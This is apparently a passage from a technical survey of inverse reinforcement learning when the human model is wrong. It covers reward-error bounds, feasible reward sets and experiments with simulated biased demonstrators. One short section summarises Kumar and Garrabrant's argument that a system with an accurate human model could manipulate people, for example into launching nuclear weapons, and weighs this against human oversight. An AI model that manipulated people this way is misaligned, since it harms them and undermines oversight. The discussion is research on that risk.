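| $R_2$ | $1 + 940 - 0.94 \times 1{,}000 = 1$ | $1 + 940 - 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = -9$ |

Going straight home is worth 0 in every case. At 0.94 she treats the two rewards alike. At 0.95 they differ by 10 points per visit, so stopping is better under $R_1$, going home is better under $R_2$, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is 1.

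Suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and we also judge its answer at 0.95 because we think the driver's extra impatience is a mistake. She behaves the same way under either of two opposite rewards, so the program gives the same answer in both cases. That answer must be at least 0.5 from one of the two rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove that the learned reward can be very wrong if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the human's, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The result applies to any human model whose predictions don't change when we apply potential shaping at the assumed discount factor. These models include perfect rationality, the Boltzmann model and probably any other model with exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount short delays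 more steeply than long ones.

The theorem shows that nearly correct parameters do not guarantee that the inferred reward will rank policies much as the true reward does. Skalse and Abate had written in 2023 that the two rankings would "presumably be *similar*" in that case. The result matters because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and an error of 0.01 would be easy to make.

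However, the counterexample depends on a very strange reward. A driver with $R_2$ gains 941 points when she reaches the viewpoint and loses 1,000 when she leaves, and the two almost cancel. If the discount factor is off by 0.01, reversing a preference worth 1 point takes potential shaping of more than 100. If it is off by 0.0001, the reversal takes more than 10,000. So the theorem covers arbitrarily small errors only because it allows arbitrarily large rewards. If both rewards were limited to between −1 and 1, shaping at the viewpoint could be at most 2, and the difference at a discount factor of 0.95 would be at most 0.02 per visit.

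For the Boltzmann model we can work out exactly what the program infers. Let $\gamma^*$ be the person's discount factor, $\tilde\gamma$ the assumed one, and $V(s')$ the most she could expect to earn from state $s'$ onwards by her own discounting. The reward

$$\tilde R(s,a,s') = R^*(s,a,s') - (\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*)\,V(s')$$

explains her behaviour perfectly. To check this, add the discounted future value $\tilde\gamma V(s')$ to both sides. The right side becomes $R^*(s,a,s') + \gamma^* V(s')$, which is what she acts on. Every other reward that fits her behaviour ranks policies the same way at $\tilde\gamma$. In effect, the program mistakes her impatience for a slight dislike of reaching places with good prospects.

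If her rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma^* = 0.94$, then $V$ is at most $1/0.06 = 16.7$ in size, so an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the reward for any one step by at most 0.17. Halving the error halves this limit. Bounded rewards therefore give a guarantee of the kind described in the question about $K$. The guarantee gets weaker as people look further ahead. With $\gamma^* = 0.98$, an error of 0.01 can change the reward by up to 0.5.

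A change of 0.17 can still reverse a preference if the person is nearly indifferent. Suppose stopping costs the driver 5 points at once and brings $v$ points one step later. She discounts at 0.94, so she values the stop at $0.94v - 5$, and the program assigns it the same value. The correct value, discounting at 0.95, is $0.95v - 5$. The program gets the sign wrong only if $v$ is between 5.26 and 5.32.

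### A floor that is more slippery than the program thinks

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about how the world works. If the person and the program assume different transition probabilities, however small the difference, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible. The proof uses redistribution over next states instead of potential shaping.

They give the example of someone moving around a grid. The floor is slippery, so when she tries to go right, she is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. The program models her as always going where she intends. One reward that fits her behaviour gives 1 point for any move with a rightward component and −1 for any with a leftward component. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for going diagonally right, with the signs reversed for left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 point on average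 under both rewards, so we can't tell from her behaviour which she has. On a floor with no slipping, trying to go right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

Here too, a smaller error requires a more extreme reward. If she slips only 1% of the time, diagonal moves must be worth 199 points to make up for the point she loses by going straight. With bounded rewards, a formula like the one for discount factors applies. If the program misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability of any action's outcomes, and $W$ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, then its estimate of an action's expected reward is off by at most $\delta W/(1-\gamma)$. As before, this assumes we judge the answer by the program's own beliefs.

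Modelling human psychology more accurately may not remove the problem. Skalse and Abate show that a human model that computes behaviour from some intermediate quantity inherits that quantity's weaknesses. For example, we could replace the Boltzmann formula with a more realistic account of how people choose between actions once they have worked out the actions' values. If those values are still the optimal $Q(s,a)$, the new model is just as sensitive to wrong transition probabilities, because redistribution does not change $Q$.

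### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Hong and colleagues bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, and Skalse and Abate prove that no such bound exists. Both are right, because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Rewards it covers | What the program sees | Measure of reward error | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound (Hong and colleagues) | Bounded, with a single best fit | An average over possible datasets | Squared parameter distance | Error is at most $2/c$ times the model error |
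| Theorem 2 (Hong and colleagues) | Any range | One dataset, chosen before the person | Parameter distance | Error can be half the range |
| Small changes in policy (Skalse and Abate) | Includes rewards that barely affect behaviour | The whole policy | STARC distance | No guarantee below 1 |
| Wrong discount factor or transitions (Skalse and Abate) | Includes arbitrarily large rewards | The whole policy | STARC distance | No guarantee below 0.5 |

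The most important difference is in which rewards they allow. Skalse and Abate let every transition have its own reward. In the viewpoint example, we can then add 0.94 points for arriving and subtract 1 for leaving, or use a thousand times those amounts, without changing anything the driver does. The log-probability of her behaviour therefore stays constant as we change the reward in this way, so $c$ is zero and the linear bound gives no guarantee. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a single best-fitting reward.

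They also assume that rewards are bounded, and their result for myopia depends on the bound. When a person discounts at 0.94 and the program assumes 0.95, the formula in the previous section gives a maximum shift of 3.3 in the value of an action if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards in $R_2$ span about 1,900 points, so the maximum shift is about 6,500. If rewards are unbounded, the shift is too, which agrees with Skalse and Abate's theorem.

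The choice of distance measure matters most for people who are nearly indifferent between outcomes. Mistaking $0.001R$ for $-0.001R$ is a negligible error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the worst possible error by STARC. The choice makes little difference in the discount example, because $R_1$ and $R_2$ are far apart by both measures.

The contrast between average and worst case matters less than it seems. Averaging over datasets keeps people like the one with the quirk at 0.99 from violating the linear bound, but the bound still holds for every true reward that meets its conditions, not just on average over people.

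### What a restriction on rewards can recover

Skalse and Abate recognise that limiting the set of possible rewards could get around their results on discount factors and transitions, if it removed every pair like $R_1$ and $R_2$. Their 2023 paper gives an extreme example in which only one transition in the whole environment carries any reward, so a wrong discount factor does no harm. The example isn't much use, because the discount factor then no longer affects which policies are optimal. A bound on the size of rewards is more practical, and the two formulas above show how much it recovers.

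Whether the limit has to apply only to the person or also to the program depends on the discount factor we use to judge the answer. In the longer paper, Skalse and Abate argue that assumptions about the true reward can't avoid these results, because for every true reward there is a very different one that explains the same behaviour. This is a problem if we judge the answer at the person's discount factor of 0.94, because the program assumes 0.95 and some of the many rewards that explain the behaviour equally well rank policies backwards at 0.94. We would then have to limit the program's choice too, for instance by favouring small rewards. If we judge the answer at 0.95, all the explanations rank policies alike, so it is enough that the person's own reward is bounded.

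Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that their results pose a "serious challenge" to inferring what people want from what they do. They expect that guaranteeing accuracy in real-world situations will be very difficult, perhaps prohibitively so. They recommend that developers use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, examine the rewards it produces, and combine it with other sources of data.

I think this is too pessimistic about discount factors and transition probabilities, where bounding the rewards is enough to keep the error in the reward in proportion to the error in the model. But someone has to supply a bound that is true of the person. Behaviour can't confirm it, since drivers with $R_1$ and $R_2$ behave identically. We rule out $R_2$ because we know that people don't gain 941 points from reaching a viewpoint and lose 1,000 from leaving it. That is a normative assumption of the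 kind Armstrong and Mindermann say value learning needs.

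## Guarantees for methods that expect the human model to be wrong

A researcher who expects the human model to be wrong can assume a limit on how large people's errors could be, then look for a method that works for anyone within that limit.

Early work dealt with wrong transition probabilities, which can ruin an inferred reward even when the error is small. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), Luca Viano and colleagues considered a system whose environment works differently from the person's. The standard maximum entropy method looks for a reward that would make the system visit each state as often as the person did, but sometimes no such reward exists. Suppose a driver with snow tyres tries to cross a mountain pass every day and succeeds 90% of the time. A self-driving car that can only get across 70% of the time can't match her, whatever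 reward it optimises. Viano and colleagues found conditions under which a solution exists. They also modified the method to allow for the mismatch, and the modified version performed better than the standard one in their experiments.

Later methods also set limits on the mistakes in people's choices.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the human model with a limit on how much each person loses through mistakes. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of time that person $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Under a reward $r$, this person's loss is

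$$\text{loss}(r, d_k) = \max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k.$$

The researcher states a limit $\epsilon_k$ on each person's loss and keeps every reward under which nobody exceeds their limit. These rewards form the *feasible reward set*. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, since otherwise we could make anyone look nearly perfect by shrinking the reward. The definition doesn't depend on how people go wrong, so it covers ignorance, habit and bias, provided the resulting loss stays within the limit.

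Suppose two drivers, Ann and Ben, choose each day between the fast road and the river road. Let $x$ be the reward for the fast road minus the reward for the river road, which lies between −1 and 1. A driver who takes the fast road with probability $p$ loses $(1-p)x$ if the fast road is better and $p|x|$ if the river road is better. A limit of $\epsilon$ therefore leaves

$$-\frac{\epsilon}{p} \;\le\; x \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-p}.$$

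The true value of $x$ is 0.6. Ann takes the fast road 70% of the time and loses 0.18 on average, while Ben takes it 90% of the time and loses 0.06.

| Drivers observed | Limits | Values of $x$ that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | −0.29 to 0.67 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −0.11 to 1 |
| Both | 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.11 to 0.67 |
| Both, with a looser limit for Ben | 0.2 and 0.3 | −0.29 to 0.67 |
| Both, with a stricter limit for Ben | 0.2 and 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.50 |

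Adding Ben removes the rewards that strongly favour the river road. In general, adding a person narrows the set of rewards if and only if they could lose more than their limit under some reward still in the set. Ben could lose up to 0.26 under the rewards that Ann's choices leave open, so adding him narrows the set if his limit is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3.

Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest loss the truly best policy could have under any reward in the set. If all the limits are correct, this loss is at most $\|d_k - d^*\|_1 + \epsilon_k$ for every person $k$, where $d^*$ describes the best policy. Ben's behaviour gives a bound of $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, and the actual loss is 0.11.

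This guarantee is only useful if somebody behaves nearly as well as possible. It also covers mixtures of several people's behaviour. A second theorem is meant to remove that requirement, provided that the people together cover enough of the environment, but its condition is almost impossible to meet. For every reward under which the best policy loses more than $\delta$, at least one of the people must get less reward than the best policy. For example, a reward might be given only for taking the river road. The best policy never takes that road, so it gets zero reward, and nobody can get less. The best policy loses 1 under this reward, so the condition fails for any $\delta$ below 1. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a loss below 1, which is the largest loss possible.

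A more basic obstacle is that adding more people can't produce an accurate answer unless at least one of the limits is small. Mixing any reward with one that values all actions equally shrinks everyone's loss in proportion, so a diluted enough version satisfies every limit. If the smallest limit is $\epsilon$, the feasible set for the two roads must therefore include a reward under which the best policy loses at least $\epsilon$. In longer tasks, this minimum loss is $\epsilon$ times the most that the best policy could lose under any reward.

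The approach does have an advantage over maximum likelihood. Suppose we add a hundred drivers who know only the river road, with a limit of 1 because we know nothing about their skill. The feasible set doesn't change, but fitting a Boltzmann model to everyone's choices will lead us to conclude that the river road is better. Kim and colleagues prove that enough such drivers can cause this error even if we model them as noisier than the others. Their proof assumes that the researcher fixes each person's temperature in advance, so it doesn't cover methods that estimate people's reliability from the data.

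Kim and colleagues compared the feasible-set method with maximum entropy on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden short cuts, where each demonstrator knew just one. The best policy for the reward that the feasible-set method chose lost 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. The best policy for the maximum entropy reward lost 0.564 with one and 0.550 with 20. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to their second theorem, but that theorem can't explain a loss as small as 0.043. Much of the improvement probably comes from the rule for choosing one reward from the set.

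They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who were each limited to one of five tools. The model scored the correct answer above a near miss 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Choosing one reward from the set

A system needs a rule for choosing among a set of rewards before it can act on them. The set always includes the constant reward, which rates every action the same and so gives no guidance. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the reward under which people's average behaviour beats a baseline by the most, where the baseline is known to be much worse, such as acting at random. For Ann and Ben, this rule picks $x = 0.67$, the top of the range. That is close to the true 0.6, but only because Ann's limit was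 close to her actual loss. With a limit of 0.3 for Ann, the rule would have picked 1.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three ways to choose what to do in a new environment when many rewards still fit:

- **Pick any reward that fits.** This works if we are lucky, but in earlier experiments it often failed to carry over to new settings.
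- **Minimise the worst possible loss.** For Ann and Ben's roads, this means taking the fast road six days in seven, which loses at most 0.095 on average whichever reward is true. Lazzati and Metelli think this approach can be too cautious, and it is generally hard to compute.
- **Minimise the average loss.** If all the remaining values of $x$ are equally likely, their average is 0.28, so the system should always take the fast road.

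Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging, but the average depends on how we weight the rewards. Giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before we have observed anyone. They propose weights that remove this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. These weights may still be inaccurate, because people aren't equally likely to want every possible thing.

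### A person with slightly different tastes

We can also limit how far a person's apparent tastes differ from her real ones. An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that she behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person with a reward $\tilde\theta^E$ close to her true reward $\theta^E$. Skalse and Abate's condition for the Boltzmann model to tolerate an error has the same form. Here $\tilde\theta^E$ must also be the same in every environment where we observe her. Up to a constant factor, the loss from using the learned reward is then at most

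$$\text{sampling error} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the most that the person herself loses, by her true reward, in any of those environments. If the only error is a wrong temperature, $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ grows with the square of the relative error, so assuming a person is 20% noisier than she is costs about four times as much as assuming 10%.

More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. So with plenty of data, the system does about as well as the person would. That is valuable in places where she has never been. But one of the main reasons for inferring what people want was to avoid their mistakes, and this bound doesn't guarantee any improvement on her systematic ones. (Random slips don't count towards $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, because the measure of value used here treats a Boltzmann-rational person as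 optimal.)

Many ordinary biases also violate the assumption that one set of tastes explains a person's behaviour everywhere. For example, the driver with an illusion of control thinks her chance of getting over the snowy pass is 93% when it is really 70%, and 99.9% when it is really 90%. An observer who assumes that her beliefs are accurate can explain her choices in both cases by supposing that she values getting over at 11.0 and getting stuck at 0.3, though her true values are 10 and −20. If the true chance falls to 50%, she judges it correctly, and setting out is worth −5 to her, but the observer would expect it to be worth 5.7. No single pair of values explains her behaviour under all three conditions, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

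### A person who is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes a limit on how slowly a person learns. The weaker of its two assumptions, no regret, is that her average loss shrinks towards zero. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and she loses at most $f(T)$ in total over $T$ choices, an observer who always copies her latest choice loses at most $1 + f(T)$. This is imitation with a delay of one step, so the guarantee is again only that the observer does about as well as the person.

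This doesn't reveal how much she values the other actions. Suppose a driver has three roads and takes the fast one every day. She has no regret if the fast road is worth 1 and the others nothing, but she also has none if all three are worth a third. These two sets of rewards are 0.82 apart, so any guess the observer makes is off by at least 0.41 for one of them, however long it watches her. If the fast road closes, the observer won't know whether she prefers one of the other two.

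The stronger assumption is that she acts Boltzmann-rationally on her current estimates of the rewards. If the total error in those estimates grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, neither does the observer's total error, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on the observer's average error therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is also inversely proportional to the probability of her rarest action, and the observer has to know her temperature beforehand. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann model isn't realistic about people's limited ability to reason, since following it exactly requires a perfect estimate of every action's value. It leaves more realistic learners to future work.

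### When the system misreads the situation

Zolnouri and Cayci prove that a system's wrong beliefs about a chatbot user's hidden goals bias the reward by at most on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average error in those beliefs. Keeping $\epsilon$ small requires past errors to fade faster than new ones build up.

Their condition for this uses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, $\kappa_P$, measures how much two different hidden states overlap in what is likely to happen next. The second, $\kappa_\Phi$, measures how much they overlap in what the system is likely to observe. In both cases we take the pair of states with the least overlap. The condition is

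$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

If this condition holds, the expected error in the beliefs at any time is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times a bound on the error that the wrong model adds in one step. For example, if $\kappa_P = 0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, then $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the expected error is at most twice that bound.

However, suppose the hidden state includes the user's goal, which stays the same throughout a conversation. Two users with different goals will still have different goals at the next step, so $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is at least 1. The guarantee therefore excludes users who know what they want and stick to it, and such users must be very common. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the system may still infer their goals correctly.

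### Where the limits come from

All these guarantees require a limit on each person's loss, on how far their apparent tastes are from their real ones, or on how slowly they learn. We can't determine this limit from behaviour alone. We can measure a person's errors only on tasks where we know what they want, so on other tasks the limit is an extrapolation or a guess.

The last two rows of the table for Ann and Ben show what happens if we guess Ben's limit wrong. If it is too loose, observing him adds nothing. If it is too strict, we rule out the true value of 0.6, and we can't detect the mistake from the data, because the constant reward satisfies any set of limits and so the feasible set never becomes empty.

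Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This is sensible for arithmetic problems, which have known answers, but it doesn't help when checking performance would require knowing what people want.

Judgements about who does better can help more. Suppose someone who knows both drivers tells us that Ben's choices are better than Ann's by at least 0.05 on average. Ben takes the fast road 20 percentage points more often, so $0.2x \ge 0.05$, and $x$ must be at least 0.25. This narrows the range for $x$ from −0.11 to 0.67 down to 0.25 to 0.67, so we know that the fast road is better. Without the 0.05 margin, we would still know that the river road isn't better. With the margin, the constant reward no longer fits, so contradictory assumptions can leave no reward that fits, which would show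 us that something is wrong.

Kim and colleagues include comparisons of this kind as an optional extra. For Ann and Ben, one such comparison rules out every reward that favours the river road, whereas any positive limit on their losses leaves open some that favour it slightly. But the comparison is a normative assumption about whose behaviour is better, and a person rather than the system has to supply it.

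### Relying less on human models

The methods above try to work despite an imperfect human model. In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should also be cautious about using human models at all. They were concerned with artificial general intelligence and wanted the field to put more effort into designs that work well without human models, alongside those that use them.

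The main safety argument for avoiding human models is that a system needs to understand people to manipulate them. For example, a system that has learned very little about people is unlikely to trick them into launching nuclear weapons. If this is right, a more accurate human model could make a system more dangerous even as it makes the inferred reward more accurate. None of the bounds on reward error include this risk.

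The main objection to avoiding human models is that it would mean giving up human oversight of how a system reasons. A system that people oversee in this way will probably learn about them to satisfy them, but the oversight could make it much safer. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that human models seem difficult to avoid. They are even harder to avoid with language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text written by people.

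Their advice seems easiest to follow for narrow technical work, such as designing a battery, where the system may not need to know much about its users. A system that infers what people want has to assume something about how they behave. It could assume only a limit on their losses, which would be little help in influencing them, but it would still learn what they want, and that knowledge is also useful for manipulation.

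## Experiments with simulated people

Researchers write programs that pursue a known reward with a chosen bias, show an observer only the programs' behaviour, and compare the reward the observer infers with the true one. This comparison requires knowing the true reward. Asking people for theirs doesn't solve the problem, because their biases may affect what they report as well as what they do. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) add in *Human irrationality* that researchers can't choose which biases a volunteer has. Real people have a mixture, including some that nobody has discovered.

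### One unknown number

Hong and colleagues ran the most direct test of the linear bound in 2022. Their simulated person moves around an 8-by-4 grid and goes in an unintended direction 30% of the time. A distant goal is worth 3 points, a nearer waypoint is worth 1, and lava squares trap anyone who enters. The observer is given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimates within the range 1 to 4. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often the person visits each square, so there was no sampling error.

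The researchers gave the simulated person one of two biases and gradually strengthened it. Someone who underestimates the chance of slipping heads for the goal when the waypoint would be a better choice, so the observer overestimates how much she values the goal. Someone who discounts the future too steeply settles for the waypoint, so the observer underestimates how much she values the goal.

In three versions of the grid, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward. Hong and colleagues describe the curves as "sub-linear", meaning that doubling the model error less than doubled the reward error. A single choice produces curves of this shape. Suppose the waypoint gives 1 point and the goal gives 3 points ten steps later, the temperature is 1, and the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.98.

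| Person's discount factor | KL divergence | Inferred value of the goal | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.005 | 2.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.94 | 0.072 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.227 | 1.28 | 1.72 |

Because the curve is sub-linear, the reward error levels off as the human model gets worse, but improving a poor model also reduces the error less than proportionally. Going from the last row to the one above cuts the KL divergence by a factor of three but the reward error by only 40%. The curve is steepest near zero, where a divergence of just 0.005 already produces an error of 0.29 points. Some of the levelling off is built into the experiment. The observer only considers values from 1 to 4, so it can't overestimate the goal by more than 1 point or underestimate it by more than 2.

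Hong and colleagues say the results agree with their theorem, but this is a weak test of it. They don't report the curvature $c$ for any of the grids, and without it we can't use the theorem to work out how steep the line should be. The experiment measures the slope of reward error against model error for a particular bias in a particular grid. The slope of reward error against the size of the bias varied between grids. In the grid where the reward error rose fastest as the person's beliefs about slipping got worse, the KL divergence also rose fastest, so the KL divergence was a better guide to the reward error than the size of the bias was.

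With only one unknown number, the observer can also make only one kind of mistake. It can't confuse the true reward with one that differs by potential shaping, because the candidates include no such reward. Skalse and Abate's negative results depend on many unknown numbers, so we can't use these grids to estimate how often those results matter in practice.

### Landing a spacecraft

Hong and colleagues repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. Here the observer infers the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 recorded actions. The observer assumes a near-optimal pilot, modelled by a neural network that Hong and colleagues trained for 600 episodes.

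One simulated pilot misjudges how much acceleration each unit of power gives. If she expects too much, she uses too little power and comes down short of the pad, so the observer puts the pad in the wrong place. Another pilot is still learning, which Hong and colleagues simulated by stopping the training early. In both cases the reward error again grew with the model error, in a relationship they again describe as sub-linear.

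The thrusters take continuous values, so Hong and colleagues' negative theorem applies here. But a pilot who misjudges her thrusters is biased in a similar way in all her actions, not just the recorded ones, and nothing like the theorem's worst case appeared.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that watching a learner may reveal only her best action. The half-trained pilot is an easy case in this respect, because the observer in Lunar Lander only needs to find out the best place to land.

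### Biases that help the observer

Chan and colleagues found that many biased people are easier to learn from than a rational person, provided that the observer knows the bias exactly. They simulated each bias by altering one part of the equation that a rational planner solves. For example, altering the probabilities gives an optimist, and shortening the planning horizon gives someone short-sighted.

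The experiments covered eight kinds of bias, at many strengths, in 20 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 2 actions each. The reward had three unknown numbers with four possible values each, so there were 64 candidate rewards. Error was measured by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. An observer who has seen nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and has a log loss of 4.16.

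After 30 observed actions, every bias except one had some strength at which the observer did better than with a rational person. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses, in which losses count for more than gains. Optimism helped most. The next most helpful bias came from the formula for the illusion of control, set to a strength that reverses its meaning, so that the person thinks all the possible outcomes of an action are almost equally likely.

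A bias helps the observer when it makes behaviour depend more on what the person wants. In one of the small grids, a rational person near a hole in the ice backs away from it whatever the two rewards are worth. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can learn which one she prefers.

The clearest results come from a simulated driver merging into traffic, who could have any of four rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so observing her reduced the log loss in predicting her reward by only 0.004. Observing a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.696, and observing one who planned five steps ahead reduced it by 0.562. These figures are close to what we would get if the short-sighted drivers had only two ways of behaving. Dividing the four rewards into two pairs reduces the log loss by 0.693, and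 separating one reward from the other three reduces it by 0.562.

A second inference method produced a single estimate of the driver's reward, and how accurate the estimate appeared depended heavily on the measure of error. With the seven-step driver, the estimated reward pointed in a very different direction from the true one (a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 is perfect), yet a car that optimised it still earned 86% of the achievable return. With the three-step driver, the similarity was 0.999 and the car earned 94% of the achievable return.

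Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality in this way requires a precise model of it.

### The person who sees only the nearer reward

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong model, one that treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with a temperature of 0.1. This harmed the observer's estimates of people's values far more than any difference between the biases did, and the estimates were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour altogether.

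They explain this with a short-sighted person on a five-by-five grid with two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4 points. She looks at most four steps ahead, so she sees only the nearer reward and walks towards it. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the nearer reward were not much smaller than the other. The observer assumes she is Boltzmann-rational, so it concludes that the far reward can't be worth much more, even though she doesn't know it is there.

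Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one 1, and treat the walk as a single choice between them. There are 25 combinations of whole-number values, so an observer who has seen nothing gives the true one a probability of 4%. When she takes the near reward, an observer who knows how far she can see learns only that it isn't worth zero, which leaves 20 combinations and raises the probability of the true one to 5%. But under the Boltzmann model, someone with these values would choose the near reward only about once in ten trillion times. An observer who uses that model therefore all but rules out the true values, and the log loss rises from 3.2 to about 32.

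This is consistent with the reassuring curves that Hong and colleagues found. The KL divergence in this example is about 30, more than a hundred times the largest in the table above. Hong and colleagues started from a perfect model and gradually added bias, while Chan and colleagues started with people whom the Boltzmann model describes very badly. Log loss is also a harsher measure than distance, because it penalises overconfidence without limit and gives no credit for being close to the right answer.

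An approximate model of a person's bias can avoid most of the damage caused by ignoring it. In many of the tests, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Some of the simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others discounted the future too steeply. An observer that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for the other still did much better than one that ignored short-sightedness altogether.

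### Options the person never had

The short-sighted person goes wrong because she doesn't consider an option that the observer thinks she rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the observer's error on its own. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

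The experiments used four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. The simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed she had chosen from another. The robot then optimised the reward it had inferred. Its regret is how much less reward it earned than a robot that knew her real options, so negative regret means the wrong assumption helped.

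| Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Both | 0.04 |
| All of the person's and some extra | Both | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's and some extra | Both | −0.001 |
| All of the person's and some extra | Only the robot's set | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's and some extra | Only the robot's set | 2.059 |

The mistakes did little harm on average when the best option was available to the person and she chose it. If the robot wrongly assumed that she had also rejected options she didn't have, it still concluded correctly that those options were worse than the one she chose.

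Freedman and colleagues also prove that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be the real one. The robot's loss from assuming set X when the truth is Y then equals its gain from assuming Y when the truth is X. Equal likelihood is doubtful outside a simulation. People often overlook options, so a robot that lists everything available will usually assume too many options rather than too few.

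The large average regret in the last row came from a few cases. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, and a single case out of 24, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of the average of 2.059. The worst outcomes occur when the person's choice is the worst of all the options the robot considers. In one example, the person has only two paths, both bad, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't consider the other path, but it does consider several shorter ones with less lava. It concludes that she likes lava and long walks, when in fact she dislikes both.

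Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set of assumed options. If the set includes everything the person could have done, it will usually include something worse than what she chose, and the robot can't get her preferences completely backwards. But this protection requires her to have had at least two options. The shopper noticed only one packet, and the driver in earlier sections knew only the river road. Enlarging the set can't help with either of them, because neither turned anything down.

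A more realistic bias also caused problems. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who considers only paths that end at the goal, because she takes "goal" to mean the place where a path must end. The best path avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so she never considered it. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

### Learning the bias from data

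The observer in these experiments uses a hand-written model of human behaviour. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model from behaviour instead. They used a differentiable planner, a neural network built to imitate the steps of planning, which takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. Training adjusts the network until it plans as the person does. The observer can then infer the person's reward by adjusting the reward input until the network's policy matches what the person did.

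The experiments simulated six kinds of people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. One kind was optimal and another was short-sighted. A third was too confident that its moves would work, and a fourth was not confident enough. The last two found immediate rewards especially tempting, but one gave in while the other foresaw the temptation and took a longer route to avoid it. Each kind came in a steady version, which always took the action that seemed best, and a noisy version, which chose actions using the Boltzmann formula.

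In one version of the method, the network first trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. The other version, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together. For comparison, Shah and colleagues fixed the network to plan optimally or to follow the Boltzmann formula. In another test, they replaced the network with an exact calculation of near-optimal planning. The scores below are the percentage of the achievable reward that a system earned by optimising the rewards it had inferred, averaged over the six kinds of people.

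| Observer's human model | Steady people | Noisy people | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Learned, without known rewards | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Network, assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the bias without known rewards barely improved on the fixed assumption that suited each person better, but it did not require knowing in advance which assumption that was. Known rewards added about seven points for noisy people and nothing for steady ones.

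With an optimal person, the exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learned networks about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. This is true for steady people, but the exact planner was much worse for noisy people, and recovered only 9% of the reward from two of the six kinds.

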